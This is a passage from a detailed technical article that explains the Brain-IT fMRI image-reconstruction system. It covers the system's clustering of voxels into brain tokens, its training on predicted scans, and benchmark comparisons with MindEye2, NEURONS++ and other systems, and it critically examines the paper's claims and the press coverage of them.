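The encoder is accurate by the standards of the field, with an average score of 0.69 for the usual four participants, compared with 0.58 for a 2025 encoder by Adeli and colleagues and 0.49 for ridge regression on DINOv2 features. The score is the squared correlation between predicted and real responses, divided by the highest value possible given the noise in the scans. Training on all eight NSD participants together improved the correlation by about 7% for participant 1 and 15% for participant 8, whose data are the hardest to predict.

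Because a voxel's embedding describes only its responses, voxels with similar functions should have similar embeddings, even in different brains. To check this, the encoder's developers sorted the embeddings of participants 1 and 2 into 20 clusters. One cluster responded most to pictures of food, and others to faces, text or outdoor scenes, although the two participants had seen different training photographs. The matching clusters lay in nearby parts of the two brains, but even after anatomical alignment, more than half of the positions in each cluster differed between the two people. A system that grouped voxels by position would therefore have put many of them in the wrong group.

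### From 40,000 voxels to 128 tokens

Brain-IT sorts the embeddings with a Gaussian mixture model. This model treats the embeddings as points drawn from a number of overlapping clouds, each with its own centre μₖ, spread Σₖ and share of the points πₖ. The probability that a voxel with embedding u belongs to cloud k is:

p(k | u) = πₖ·N(u; μₖ, Σₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ·N(u; μⱼ, Σⱼ)

N is the bell-shaped normal density in 256 dimensions. Beliy and colleagues use the same 128 clusters for all participants. Each person has about 40,000 voxels, so a cluster contains about 310 of them on average. A voxel in one brain still has no exact counterpart in another, but each voxel now belongs to a cluster that exists in every brain.

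The decoder condenses each cluster into a list of 512 numbers, called a Brain Token. For this it uses a second set of voxel embeddings, with 512 numbers each, which training adjusts for decoding. Leaving out some scaling and learned linear maps, the calculation for cluster k is:

tokenₖ = Σ wᵥ·(aᵥ·eᵥ), where wᵥ = exp(cₖ·aᵥeᵥ) / Σₘ exp(cₖ·aₘeₘ)

Both sums cover only the voxels in cluster k. The response of voxel v in the scan is aᵥ, and its decoding embedding is eᵥ. Cluster k has its own learned list, cₖ, which is the same for every subject and determines how much weight each voxel gets.

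If two voxels in a cluster have similar embeddings, the sum averages their responses and reduces the noise. If their embeddings point in different directions, their responses go into different parts of the token and remain distinguishable. A cluster can therefore contain voxels for several parts of the visual field without necessarily mixing their responses.

Only Brain-IT's voxel embeddings are specific to each person. They contain about 20 million numbers (40,000 voxels × 512 values each). MindEye2's linear map for participant 1 contains about 64 million, even though it covers fewer than half as many voxels.

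### Reading image features from the tokens

The next part of the network turns the 128 Brain Tokens into image features. It has one "query token" for each feature list it predicts, such as the features of one patch of the picture. The query tokens are learned during training and start out the same for every scan. Each one gathers information from the Brain Tokens through attention, so a query for the upper left of the picture can draw mainly on clusters that carry information about that area.

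Five more blocks follow this first reading. In each block, the Brain Tokens exchange information with one another, and then the query tokens read from them again. The exchange could help when one cluster's signal is ambiguous. For example, a tan patch in the upper left might be a giraffe's neck or a tree trunk, and clusters that respond to animals could show which it is. A final layer converts each query token to the length of the feature list it predicts.

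Beliy and colleagues contrast this direct route from brain regions to parts of the picture with the global summaries in earlier systems. All the query tokens still read from the same 128 tokens, but those contain 65,536 numbers, more than the scan itself and 16 times as many as MindEye2's summary.

### The semantic branch

The team trains this network twice, once to predict content and once to predict layout. The content version, or semantic branch, predicts the 256 CLIP image tokens that MindEye2's generator takes as input. The team first trains it to minimize the squared error between its predictions and the photograph's CLIP tokens, then trains it together with the generator for ten more passes through the data.

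Joint training probably helps because training on the decoder's output lets the generator adapt to the decoder's typical errors. When a scan is ambiguous, a decoder trained with squared error tends to predict something in between the plausible answers, which differs from the real CLIP tokens the generator was first trained on. MindEye used its diffusion prior to deal with a similar mismatch.

### The low-level branch

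The layout version predicts features from five layers of VGG-16, an image-classification network from 2014. Like AlexNet's, VGG-16's layers run from edges and colours to more complex patterns. The features are computed from a version of the photograph reduced to 112 by 112 pixels. The smaller size limits the number of positions, but Brain-IT still requires 7,190 query tokens. Training on all of them at once would take too much memory, so the team samples 1,232 for each training example. The training loss is contrastive, like MindEye's.

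The features then have to become a picture. Brain-IT searches for one whose VGG features match the predicted ones, F̂, using a method called Deep Image Prior, which Dmitry Ulyanov and colleagues introduced in 2018:

choose θ to minimise Σₗ d( VGGₗ(g(z; θ)), F̂ₗ )

Here z is random noise, g is an untrained network that turns z into a picture, θ is the network's weights, and d measures the difference between two sets of features. The sum counts the five VGG layers equally. This method starts with an untrained network for every scan and adjusts its weights over 2,000 steps to produce a single picture, whereas developers normally train an image network once on many pictures.

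Many pictures have similar VGG features, including some full of speckle. An untrained convolutional network produces smooth, connected shapes much more readily than speckle, so the search tends to end at a picture with coherent areas of colour. The GAN in Takagi and Nishimoto's follow-up system served the same purpose, but it had learned from photographs and could add familiar objects. The untrained network has not learned any objects it could add, although VGG and the decoder have both learned from photographs.

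In one of the team's examples, the resulting picture shows the colours of a computer screen and the desk beneath it. In another, it shows the outlines of two giraffes.

### Combining layout and content

Brain-IT enlarges the coarse picture to 256 by 256 pixels, adds a moderate amount of noise and passes it to the generator along with the 256 predicted CLIP tokens, which guide the denoising. The generator's schedule has 38 denoising steps, and Brain-IT starts at the noise level of step 14. Because the generator skips the noisiest steps, it takes most of the image's broad arrangement from the coarse picture.

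An earlier starting step would add more noise and let the CLIP tokens change more of the picture, including the positions of objects. A later one would preserve more of the coarse picture, but also more of its errors. For example, if the low-level branch has drawn a brown blob where there was a dog, the starting step must be early enough for the generator to turn the blob into a dog.

Finally, Beliy and colleagues report that MindEye2's refinement step makes the picture slightly more realistic, for example by smoothing textures and correcting a cat's eyes.

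### Training on predicted scans

Brain-IT supplements the limited NSD data with about 120,000 photographs from the unlabeled part of COCO, which nobody had viewed in the scanner. The Universal Brain Encoder predicts how each of the eight participants would have responded to every photograph, and the decoder trains on these predicted scans alongside the real ones. On each pass through the data, one participant's predicted scan is picked at random for each added photograph, which gives about 15,000 predicted scans per person.

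The encoder learned only from the training scans, so the predicted scans contain no test measurements. But the added photographs come from the same collection as the test photographs and give the training set more pictures of similar kinds.

Brain-IT also trains on only part of each scan. For every example, it draws 15,000 voxels at random, with repeats, from the roughly 40,000 available, which covers about 12,500 different voxels (31%) on average. This saves memory and keeps the decoder from relying too heavily on particular voxels. Training the decoder takes about 60 hours of computing time on an Nvidia H100 chip, two-thirds of it for the joint training stage.

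To adapt Brain-IT to a new person, the team first fits the encoder's voxel embeddings to that person's scans, keeping the rest of the encoder fixed. This needs little data. In the encoder's own tests, fitting the embeddings to 100 examples from participant 1 gave better predictions than training a new encoder on all 9,000. The team uses the fitted embeddings to assign the new voxels to the existing 128 clusters and to initialize the decoding embeddings. It then trains only the decoding embeddings, using both the new person's real scans and scans predicted by the adapted encoder, so even in the one-hour setting the decoder trains on more than an hour's worth of scans.

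### What each branch contributes

Beliy and colleagues also scored pictures from each branch alone, averaged over the usual four participants:

| Score | Low-level branch | Semantic branch | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr (higher is better) | 0.438 | 0.336 | 0.386 |
| SSIM (higher is better) | 0.505 | 0.431 | 0.486 |
| Alex(2) (higher is better) | 97.4% | 98.5% | 98.4% |
| Alex(5) (higher is better) | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
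| Inception (higher is better) | 95.9% | 96.1% | 97.3% |
| CLIP (higher is better) | 85.8% | 95.2% | 96.4% |
| EfficientNet distance (lower is better) | 0.688 | 0.602 | 0.564 |
| SwAV distance (lower is better) | 0.480 | 0.345 | 0.320 |

Most of Brain-IT's improvement over MindEye2 in layout, as measured by PixCorr and SSIM, comes from the low-level branch. The semantic branch alone scores close to MindEye2's final images, which have a PixCorr of 0.322 and an SSIM of 0.431. Adding the low-level branch provides 0.050 of Brain-IT's 0.064 lead on PixCorr and all of its lead on SSIM.

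The semantic branch also improves on MindEye2, but this doesn't show in a comparison with MindEye2's finished pictures, because those include some of the blurry layout picture that MindEye2 also produces. MindEye2's unrefined pictures, which like the semantic branch rely on CLIP tokens alone, have a PixCorr of only 0.278 and an SSIM of 0.328. Brain-IT's predicted tokens, or its retrained generator, evidently preserve more of the layout. The semantic branch also has the highest Alex(2) score of the three versions, so the low-level branch doesn't improve that score.

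Brain-IT's coarse pictures contain much more than a blur. MindEye2's blurry pictures come fairly close to them on PixCorr and beat them on SSIM, but score just 70.5% on Alex(2) and 57.2% on CLIP, against 97.4% and 85.8% for Brain-IT's. Some of this difference may come from the search matching VGG features, which resemble the AlexNet features behind the Alex scores. This is less likely to explain the difference in CLIP scores. A coarse picture with the right shapes and colours seems to reveal a good deal about what the image shows.

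When the generator turns the coarse picture into a finished one, PixCorr falls from 0.438 to 0.386. The CLIP score rises from 85.8% to 96.4%, which cuts the average number of better-matching alternatives from about 142 to 36. The final stage therefore makes the content more accurate but loses some of the layout. It is uncertain how much of this loss a viewer would notice, because PixCorr favours blurred pictures when details are uncertain and the generator replaces soft areas with sharp ones. Some of the loss may come from slightly misplaced edges and textures, with the objects still in roughly the right positions. The small increase in Alex(2), from 97.4% to 98.4%, is consistent with this.

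A better starting layout also improves content. The combined pictures score better than those from the semantic branch alone on all four content measures. For example, the SwAV distance falls from 0.345 to 0.320. A giraffe-shaped area in the starting picture probably makes it easier for the generator to draw a giraffe when the CLIP tokens are ambiguous.

### Whether functional clusters matter

The team tested its way of grouping voxels by replacing functional clusters with anatomical ones, based on each voxel's position on a standard brain surface. It also varied the number of functional clusters from 8 to 512. The version without added photographs is included here for comparison:

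| Version | PixCorr | SSIM | Alex(2) | CLIP | EfficientNet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Brain-IT, 128 functional clusters | 0.386 | 0.486 | 98.4% | 96.4% | 0.564 |
| Anatomical clusters | 0.378 | 0.491 | 98.1% | 95.6% | 0.589 |
| 8 functional clusters | 0.379 | 0.492 | 97.6% | 95.6% | 0.588 |
| 32 functional clusters | 0.383 | 0.486 | 98.2% | 96.0% | 0.576 |
| 512 functional clusters | 0.392 | 0.491 | 98.5% | 96.1% | 0.569 |
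| Without added photographs | 0.365 | 0.494 | 97.5% | 95.2% | 0.592 |

Functional clusters do slightly better than anatomical ones on every score except SSIM. They raise PixCorr by 0.008, while the low-level branch raises it by 0.050. With anatomical clusters, Brain-IT would still be well ahead of MindEye2 on PixCorr, so functional clustering, which gives the system much of its neuroscientific appeal, explains little of its lead with full data.

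Functional clusters might matter more when there is little data from a person, because they give the decoder information about what a new voxel does before it has learned much about that voxel. The anatomical test used 40 hours of data per person, enough for the decoder to learn much of this without the clusters.

The number of clusters also has little effect. Increasing it from 8 to 128 improves PixCorr by 0.007 and the CLIP score by 0.8 points. Beyond 128, PixCorr rises slightly and the CLIP score falls slightly, but differences this small could be chance variation between training runs.

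The version with eight clusters is also relevant to the team's criticism of global summaries. Its eight tokens of 512 numbers each total 4,096 numbers, the same size as MindEye2's summary, and are all that the rest of the network receives from the scan. Yet its PixCorr is 0.379, against MindEye2's 0.322. The size of the summary therefore can't be the main reason for MindEye2's weaker layout. The difference more likely comes from how Brain-IT uses the summary, including its separate prediction of VGG features, and from its additional voxels and training data.

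SSIM is slightly higher in the version with anatomical clusters, the one with eight clusters and the one without added photographs, although most other scores are worse in all three. This is another reason not to rely on SSIM.

### Why predicted scans help

Without the added photographs and their predicted scans, PixCorr falls from 0.386 to 0.365 and the CLIP score from 96.4% to 95.2%. The added photographs have a larger effect than the choice of clusters and account for about a third of Brain-IT's PixCorr lead over MindEye2.

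The encoder that produces the predicted scans learned from the same real scans as the decoder, so it may seem odd that the predicted scans help at all. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this with Brain-IT, MindEye2 and Brain-Diffuser in *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*. They retrained Brain-IT without its added photographs, so that all three systems started from real scans only, and then gave each system scans predicted by the Universal Brain Encoder.

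In one test, all photographs of one broad type, such as animals, were removed from a participant's training data, and the decoder was then tested on photographs of that type. With all the training data, an object detector found 49.5% of the photographed objects in Brain-IT's reconstructions. This fell to 31.2% without that participant's scans for the relevant type, and rose to 38.6% when predicted scans of the missing photographs were added. For MindEye2, the figures were 44.3%, 9.6% and 28.8%.

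Control tests on participant 1 showed that extra training data alone did not explain the improvement. Correctly matched predicted scans closed 64% of the gap between a decoder trained without scans of the missing type and one trained on real ones. The same number of predicted scans for other types of photograph closed 2% of the gap, and pairing photographs of the missing type with predicted scans of something else closed 12%.

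Kim and colleagues attribute the benefit to where prior knowledge enters each model. An encoder starts from the photograph, and DINOv2 already has useful features for a zebra, so the encoder only has to relate such features to voxels, which it can learn from other pictures. A decoder starts from the scan, and its image generator's knowledge of zebras doesn't help it identify which pattern of brain activity corresponds to one. The predicted scans supply examples of such patterns. In support of this explanation, an encoder built on a randomly initialised vision network gave almost no benefit, while simple ridge regression on DINOv2 features was useful.

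The same experiment offers some evidence for Brain-IT's design. MindEye2 and Brain-IT both trained on other participants' scans of the missing type. MindEye2 kept only 22% of its original score, no more than Brain-Diffuser, which trains on one person and so had no such scans. Brain-IT kept 63% without using predicted scans. Its shared clusters and weights may let it apply what it learns from one brain to another. Brain-IT also trains on all participants at once, whereas MindEye2 pretrains on other people and then adapts to the target participant, which may cause it to forget the missing type.

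In a second experiment, the researchers varied the number of real photographs from 225 to 9,000 and added three predicted scans per photograph, equal to the number of real scans. They estimated that adding the predicted scans improved Brain-IT as much as using about 1.9 times as many real photographs would have, compared with 2.2 times for MindEye2 and 2.4 for Brain-Diffuser. Even with all 9,000 photographs, the predicted scans improved nearly all of Brain-IT's scores. A random set of 225 photographs, about an hour's worth, has five or fewer examples of about 31 of COCO's 80 object categories, so predicted scans can add many examples that small training sets lack.

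With equal amounts of training data, real scans of the missing type of photograph gave better results than predicted scans. Extra photographs that did not include the missing type gave no comparable gain.

### When predicted scans stop helping

A June 2026 study from Meta by Benchetrit and colleagues found clearer limits. The researchers used TRIBE v2, an encoder trained on more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people watching videos or listening to speech. Unlike the Universal Brain Encoder, it predicted an average person's response and was not adjusted to the participant whose scans the decoder would read. It had also never been trained on still pictures, so the researchers presented each photograph as a motionless three-second video.

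Decoders were trained on different mixtures of real and predicted scans, then tested on how often the right photograph was among their ten best matches for a real scan. The tests used NSD and BOLD5000, a smaller dataset from a 3-tesla scanner. Predicted scans helped most when real ones were scarce. Adding them to 10% of the real NSD data improved a ridge regression decoder's results by up to 53%, and the largest gain across the two datasets was 68%. Half the real NSD data plus four times as many predicted scans gave about 90% of the performance of the full real dataset.

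The gains shrank as the amount of real data grew, and adding too many predicted scans stopped helping or made results worse. Ridge regression on NSD worked best with about eight predicted scans per real one, while a neural network decoder stopped improving at around four. The ridge decoder performed at chance on NSD when trained only on predicted scans, which suggests that an average person's response leaves out much of what a decoder needs to decode an individual's brain activity.

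The team also tested reconstruction with a system called DynaDiff, using all the real NSD photographs. Adding one predicted scan for each real one raised PixCorr from 0.055 to 0.145 and Alex(2) from 86.2% to 90.9%. With two per real scan, the scores fell back towards their original level but stayed above it. These gains are less surprising because the researchers kept only one showing of each photograph, so even the full dataset was only about 10 hours of viewing per person.

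Brain-IT adds about 1.7 photographs for every one that a participant saw in the scanner, a modest ratio compared with those in the Meta study. Its predicted scans also imitate that participant's own scans, which may make them less likely to do harm. But Beliy and colleagues tested only 120,000 added photographs against none, so a different number might work better. The best number probably also depends on how much real data a person has provided. Predicted scans make up a far larger share of the training data in the one-hour setting than they do with 40 hours.

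## What Brain-IT scored against earlier systems

Beliy and colleagues compare Brain-IT with ten earlier systems on the eight standard scores. The table below gives their figures for Brain-IT and five of the others. Every system was trained on the full NSD data, and each score is an average over participants 1, 2, 5 and 7. Brain-IT's main scores are the same in the preprint and the ICLR version.

| Score | Osaka | NeuroPictor | NeuroVLA | MindEye2 | MindTuner | Brain-IT |
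|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | 0.246 | 0.229 | 0.265 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.386 |
| SSIM | 0.410 | 0.375 | 0.357 | 0.431 | 0.421 | 0.486 |
| Alex(2) | 78.9% | 96.5% | 93.1% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 98.4% |
| Alex(5) | 85.6% | 98.4% | 97.1% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 99.5% |
| Inception | 83.8% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 95.4% | 95.6% | 97.3% |
| CLIP | 82.1% | 93.3% | 97.5% | 93.0% | 93.8% | 96.4% |
| EfficientNet distance (lower is better) | 0.811 | 0.639 | 0.633 | 0.619 | 0.612 | 0.564 |
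| SwAV distance (lower is better) | 0.504 | 0.350 | 0.321 | 0.344 | 0.340 | 0.320 |

Brain-IT has the best result on seven of the eight scores, and NeuroVLA has the best CLIP score.

Brain-IT clearly improves layout. PixCorr rises by about a fifth, from 0.322 to 0.386, after MindEye, MindEye2 and MindTuner had all scored within 0.003 of one another. SSIM rises from 0.431 to 0.486. Blurring a picture can raise both scores, but it lowers the two AlexNet scores, and Brain-IT improves on those too. On Alex(2), it loses 1.6% of its comparisons, against 3.5% for NeuroPictor, the best earlier system on that score. Blur therefore can't explain Brain-IT's lead, although all four scores measure layout only indirectly.

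The improvement in content is smaller and less consistent. Brain-IT's EfficientNet distance of 0.564 is well below MindTuner's 0.612. However, Brain-IT leads NeuroVLA by only half a percentage point on Inception and trails it by 1.1 points on CLIP. Their SwAV distances differ by only 0.001.

The scores have different scales, so the gains are easier to compare as shares of the possible improvement. The near-copies that MindEye2's generator made from true CLIP embeddings provide a rough upper limit. Brain-IT closes about 18% of the gap between MindEye2 and those near-copies on PixCorr, 15% on EfficientNet and 8% on SwAV. These percentages are rough because the near-copies came from different photographs. They suggest that Brain-IT improves on MindEye2 in both layout and content, somewhat more in layout, and that most of the gap remains on all three scores.

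### Less saturated scores

The three additional scores, which Beliy and colleagues report only for participant 1, separate the systems more clearly:

| System | 1,000-way CLIP retrieval | Colour SSIM | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroPictor | 25.5% | 0.375 | 0.628 |
| MindEye2 | 23.8% | 0.383 | 0.624 |
| MindTuner | 23.1% | 0.371 | 0.638 |
| Brain-IT | 39.3% | 0.472 | 0.596 |

Brain-IT passes the 1,000-way retrieval test for about 138 more of the 1,000 test photographs than NeuroPictor, an increase of just over half. The sampling error on this 13.8-point lead is about two percentage points, so the lead is not due to a chance selection of photographs. Brain-IT still fails the test for about 607 photographs. The comparison leaves out NeuroVLA, the only system that beats Brain-IT on the easier CLIP test.

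Brain-IT leads MindEye2 by 0.089 on colour SSIM and by 0.055 on greyscale SSIM. The greyscale figures are averages over four people, so the comparison is rough, but it supports Irani's claim that Brain-IT makes fewer mistakes with colour.

The difference on LPIPS is much smaller. Brain-IT's distance is only about 4% lower than MindEye2's, even though Brain-IT's low-level branch was trained on features similar to those LPIPS uses. The four systems' scores are much closer to one another than to 0, the score for an exact copy. LPIPS tends to agree with human judgement, so Brain-IT's pictures may not look much better to people. The preprint reports no experiment with human raters to test this.

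Beliy and colleagues calculated all three of these scores themselves, using reconstructions that the other systems' developers had published or sent on request. Differences in scoring code therefore can't account for the results.

### One hour of data from a new person

The next table gives the scores for the one-hour setting. It includes MindEye2 with 40 hours of data, because Beliy and colleagues describe their one-hour results as comparable to those of earlier methods trained on the full recordings. The last column compares one-hour Brain-IT with 40-hour MindEye2.

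| Score | MindEye2, 1 hour | MindTuner, 1 hour | Brain-IT, 1 hour | MindEye2, 40 hours | Brain-IT (1 hour) or MindEye2 (40 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | 0.195 | 0.224 | 0.331 | 0.322 | Brain-IT |
| SSIM | 0.419 | 0.420 | 0.473 | 0.431 | Brain-IT |
| Alex(2) | 84.2% | 87.8% | 97.1% | 96.1% | Brain-IT |
| Alex(5) | 90.6% | 93.6% | 98.6% | 98.6% | Equal |
| Inception | 81.2% | 84.8% | 94.4% | 95.4% | MindEye2 |
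| CLIP | 79.2% | 83.5% | 93.0% | 93.0% | Equal |
| EfficientNet distance (lower is better) | 0.810 | 0.780 | 0.648 | 0.619 | MindEye2 |
| SwAV distance (lower is better) | 0.468 | 0.440 | 0.370 | 0.344 | MindEye2 |

With equal data, Brain-IT performs far better than MindTuner and MindEye2. On the CLIP test, an average of about 70 alternatives match Brain-IT's reconstruction better than the right answer does, less than half as many as for MindTuner. Brain-IT's advantage is larger when data is scarce. Its PixCorr lead over MindEye2 is 0.136 with one hour of data and 0.064 with 40 hours. With one hour, Brain-IT keeps 86% of its full-data PixCorr, while MindTuner keeps 70% and MindEye2 61%. This is consistent with how Brain-IT adapts, which requires changing only the voxel embeddings and supplements real scans with predicted ones.

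The claim that Brain-IT after one hour is comparable to earlier systems trained on 40 hours holds up reasonably well for most of them, though Brain-IT does not match the best earlier result on every score. Compared with MindEye2 trained on 40 hours, it is ahead on three layout scores and level on the fourth. In content, it is level on CLIP and slightly behind on the other three scores. Its content scores are about as good as those of the original MindEye, which after 40 hours include 93.3% on CLIP and an EfficientNet distance of 0.648. They are below those of NeuroVLA, which gets 97.5% on CLIP with full data.

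Brain-IT does better with all 40 hours of scanning data than with one hour. Its PixCorr rises from 0.331 to 0.386, and the average number of better-matching alternatives on CLIP falls from 70 to 36. Researchers who want the most faithful pictures therefore still have a reason to scan people for longer.

### Fifteen and thirty minutes

Beliy and colleagues also adapted Brain-IT to participant 1 with smaller amounts of data:

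| Score for participant 1 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | 0.336 | 0.378 | 0.396 |
| SSIM | 0.476 | 0.480 | 0.484 |
| Alex(2) | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Alex(5) | 98.4% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Inception | 90.7% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| CLIP | 91.3% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| EfficientNet distance (lower is better) | 0.706 | 0.652 | 0.619 |
| SwAV distance (lower is better) | 0.404 | 0.372 | 0.348 |

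For the same participant, MindEye2 has a PixCorr of 0.235 and a CLIP score of 80.8% with one hour of data, and 0.374 and 93.6% with 40 hours. With 15 minutes of data, Brain-IT does much better than MindEye2 with one hour, but not as well as MindEye2 with 40 hours. With 30 minutes, Brain-IT scores 0.378 and 93.3%, about the same as MindEye2 with 40 hours. The appendix to the Brain-IT paper describes reconstructions from less than an hour of data as comparable to those of earlier methods trained on 40 hours, which these two scores support for 30 minutes of data but only partly for 15.

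Having less data hurts the content of the reconstructions most. With 15 minutes of data, about 93 alternatives score higher than the correct answer on Inception, compared with about 41 with an hour. SSIM hardly changes, which was also true for MindEye2.

Participant 1 is also an easier case than average. With one hour of data, Brain-IT's PixCorr is 0.396 for this participant and 0.331 across all four, so the other three average about 0.31. They would probably also score lower than Participant 1 with 15 or 30 minutes of data, but Beliy and colleagues don't report those results.

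The appendix also equates 15 minutes of data with "450 fMRI samples", but NSD showed one photograph every four seconds, which gives at most 225 in 15 minutes. A full NSD session had 750 showings in about an hour, or about 188 per 15 minutes. The Princeton experiment of Iyer and colleagues had a similar pace, with 693 showings in a session. At NSD's rate, 450 samples would take about 36 minutes to collect, or longer if each sample were an average over repeated showings of a photograph.

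Either the number of samples or the number of minutes seems to be wrong, and the public code doesn't show which. Its instructions cover training on the full data and list the code for adapting Brain-IT to new people as a roadmap item. Beliy and colleagues repeated the 15-minute figure on their ICLR slide, where they advertise faithful reconstruction from that amount of data.

If the model had 450 samples, the "15-minute" result needed more than half an hour of scanning. It would still be impressive, because MindEye2 had 750 samples in its one-hour test and scored much lower. The same rate may also apply to the one-hour results, which would be more serious because they would then use 1,800 samples, more than twice as many as MindEye2 and MindTuner had. The appendix gives a sample count only for the 15-minute result, so it doesn't rule this out.

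That would probably change the size of Brain-IT's one-hour lead somewhat, but not the order of the systems. If MindEye2's PixCorr for participant 1 rises by the same amount each time the data doubles, from 0.235 after one hour to 0.374 after 40, it would reach about 0.27 with 1,800 samples (2.4 sessions), still far below Brain-IT's 0.396.

### Whether the comparison is fair

Beliy and colleagues took the earlier systems' eight standard scores from publications rather than rerunning the systems. One source was the MindEye2 paper, whose team had recalculated the scores of several older systems. Beliy's team trained Brain-IT on all 40 sessions and tested it on all 1,000 shared photographs. Some earlier systems were trained on only 37 sessions, and the scores for five, including NeuroVLA and NeuroPictor, come from 982 test photographs.

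MindEye has both original and recalculated scores, which show how much such differences can matter. Its PixCorr rose from 0.309 to 0.319 when recalculated, while its Alex(2) score fell from 94.7% to 92.8% and its CLIP score from 94.1% to 93.3%. Brain-IT's lead of 0.064 on PixCorr is more than six times the change in MindEye's score. Its lead of 1.9 points over NeuroPictor on Alex(2) is no larger than MindEye's change on that metric, so that lead is less secure than it looks.

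The 18 missing test photographs can't have much effect on the larger differences. If NeuroVLA had performed at chance on all 18, its CLIP score would have fallen from 97.5% to about 96.6%, so it would still rank first, slightly above Brain-IT's 96.4%. But the missing photographs could erase Brain-IT's lead on SwAV. NeuroVLA would tie if its average distance on them were about 0.27 instead of 0.32, which could easily happen by chance.

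The three extra sessions also make little difference. MindEye2's PixCorr rises by 0.127 between one and 40 hours of data. If each doubling of the data adds the same amount, going from 37 to 40 sessions adds about 0.003. Beliy and colleagues also call the difference relatively minor.

Both test sets remained in use after Brain-IT appeared. *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction* (2026) describes a system tested on 982 photographs, while *BrainJanus* (2026) uses all 1,000. Readers who compare scores across papers will therefore still find results from different test sets.

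Averaging a participant's responses to repeated showings of a test photograph can change the results considerably. MindEye's PixCorr is 0.309 with averaged scans and 0.255 with a single viewing, a difference almost as large as Brain-IT's lead over MindEye2. Beliy and colleagues do not say whether they averaged the test scans.

Their description of the data weakly suggests that they averaged repeated scans of the same photograph. They count about 73,000 pairs of images and scans, roughly one for each distinct photograph in NSD's design. But each participant had between 22,000 and 30,000 viewings, according to *Versatile Framework with Semantic and Structural guidance for Image Reconstruction*, which makes at least 176,000 for all eight. The lower count would fit one averaged scan per photograph, but it could also be a loose way of counting the photographs.

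The omission does not give Brain-IT an obvious advantage over its main rivals, because the Osaka system and MindEye2 also used averaged test scans. The comparison is like for like if Brain-IT averaged its scans too, and its lead is more impressive if it used single viewings, which would have made the task harder. The detail matters more for practical use, where a person might see something only once.

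The full-data scores are averages over four people, with no error bars or separate figures for each participant. Scores can differ a great deal between participants. For a later system, NEURONS++, PixCorr ranges from 0.311 for participant 7 to 0.424 for participant 1, a gap nearly twice as large as Brain-IT's lead over MindEye2. Every system was tested on the same four people, so a participant whose data is easier to reconstruct from raises every system's average, but the averages don't show whether Brain-IT wins for each person.

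In the one-hour results, Brain-IT leads MindEye2 on PixCorr by 0.161 for participant 1 and by an average of about 0.127 for the other three, so the lead does not come from participant 1 alone.

Chance variation between photographs is also unlikely to explain the main layout result. If PixCorr varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average over 1,000 photographs would have a standard error of about 0.006, a tenth of Brain-IT's lead over MindEye2. Scores could also vary if the same system were trained again, but Beliy and colleagues do not report that variation. The larger uncertainty is how results would vary across a population, since these come from four participants in one experiment.

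Beliy and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data to choose settings and the best saved version of each model, which makes it less likely that they tuned Brain-IT to the test photographs.

Even with identical test conditions, the scores would compare complete systems, including Brain-IT's additional voxels and predicted scans, and not network designs alone.

### What the press coverage got wrong about data and speed

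MindEye2 adapted to new people with one hour of fMRI data in 2024, and MindTuner did the same soon afterwards. The Brain-IT paper compares all three systems in this setting. Irani's claim in Jeffay's article that, unlike Brain-IT, "every other model requires dozens of hours of brain scans" is therefore not correct as it stands. The earlier systems did, however, need far more data to match the quality of Brain-IT's one-hour results.

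The hour of scans also covers only the last part of the training. Avi Blizovsky (2026), writing for the Israeli science site Hayadan, points out that this is the amount needed to adapt a trained system, and that nobody could build the whole system from it. Brain-IT's developers first need many hours of scans from other people.

Some research aims to eliminate even the last hour of training data from a new person. *The Pictorial Cortex*, by Huo and colleagues, describes a system that reconstructs pictures for people whose scans were not used in training. They combined four datasets, including NSD, to train the system on more people. They also cite an earlier experiment with 177 people watching films, in which decoding for new people depended strongly on how many others had contributed training data. A system of this kind needs less training data from a new person than Brain-IT does, but its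 task is harder and the two papers do not provide a like-for-like comparison of quality.

Brain-IT reduces the time a new person has to spend in the scanner before the system can decode their brain activity. Calling it the "fastest" system without explaining this is also misleading, because the saving doesn't show how quickly it produces each picture.

Brain-IT reconstructs images fairly slowly, because each new scan requires its own 2,000-step search for the coarse picture before the image generator can start. Beliy and colleagues give training times but no time per picture. Adapting the system to a new person also takes computing time after the scan.

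The Princeton system is a better example of fast reconstruction. It needs about 14 seconds per photograph, but its speed makes it considerably less accurate. Blizovsky also notes that fMRI has difficulty with images that change faster than the scanner takes measurements.

### How a later system compares

*NEURONS++* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) presented a system from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that reconstructs both photographs and videos. It starts with an encoder like MindEye2's, then predicts, in sequence, the outline of the main object, the types of object present, a written description and a blurry picture. An SDXL generator produces the photographs, guided mainly by the predicted image features, the outline and the description. A second SDXL model then refines them.

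Wang and colleagues report the best average PixCorr in their comparison, 0.355, with 0.331 for Brain-IT. But 0.331 is Brain-IT's score after one hour of data from each person. All eight numbers in the paper's Brain-IT row come from the one-hour setting, although NEURONS++ itself trained on about 30,000 samples per person from all 40 sessions. The correct full-data comparison looks quite different:

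| Score | NEURONS++, 40 hours | Brain-IT as listed by Wang and colleagues (1 hour) | Brain-IT, 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixCorr | 0.355 | 0.331 | 0.386 |
| SSIM | 0.457 | 0.473 | 0.486 |
| Alex(2) | 96.8% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Alex(5) | 98.8% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Inception | 96.2% | 94.4% | 97.3% |
| CLIP | 93.8% | 93.0% | 96.4% |
| EfficientNet distance (lower is better) | 0.612 | 0.648 | 0.564 |
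| SwAV distance (lower is better) | 0.365 | 0.370 | 0.320 |

With full data, Brain-IT is ahead on all eight scores. Even after one hour of data it beats NEURONS++ on SSIM and Alex(2).

NEURONS++ improves on MindEye2, whose encoder design it borrows. It has a higher PixCorr (0.355 against 0.322) and does better on six of the other seven scores, although some of these gains are small. It does worse only on SwAV distance, where lower is better (0.365 against 0.344). Its sequence of predictions seems to contribute to the better layout, since removing it reduced participant 1's PixCorr from 0.424 to 0.388.

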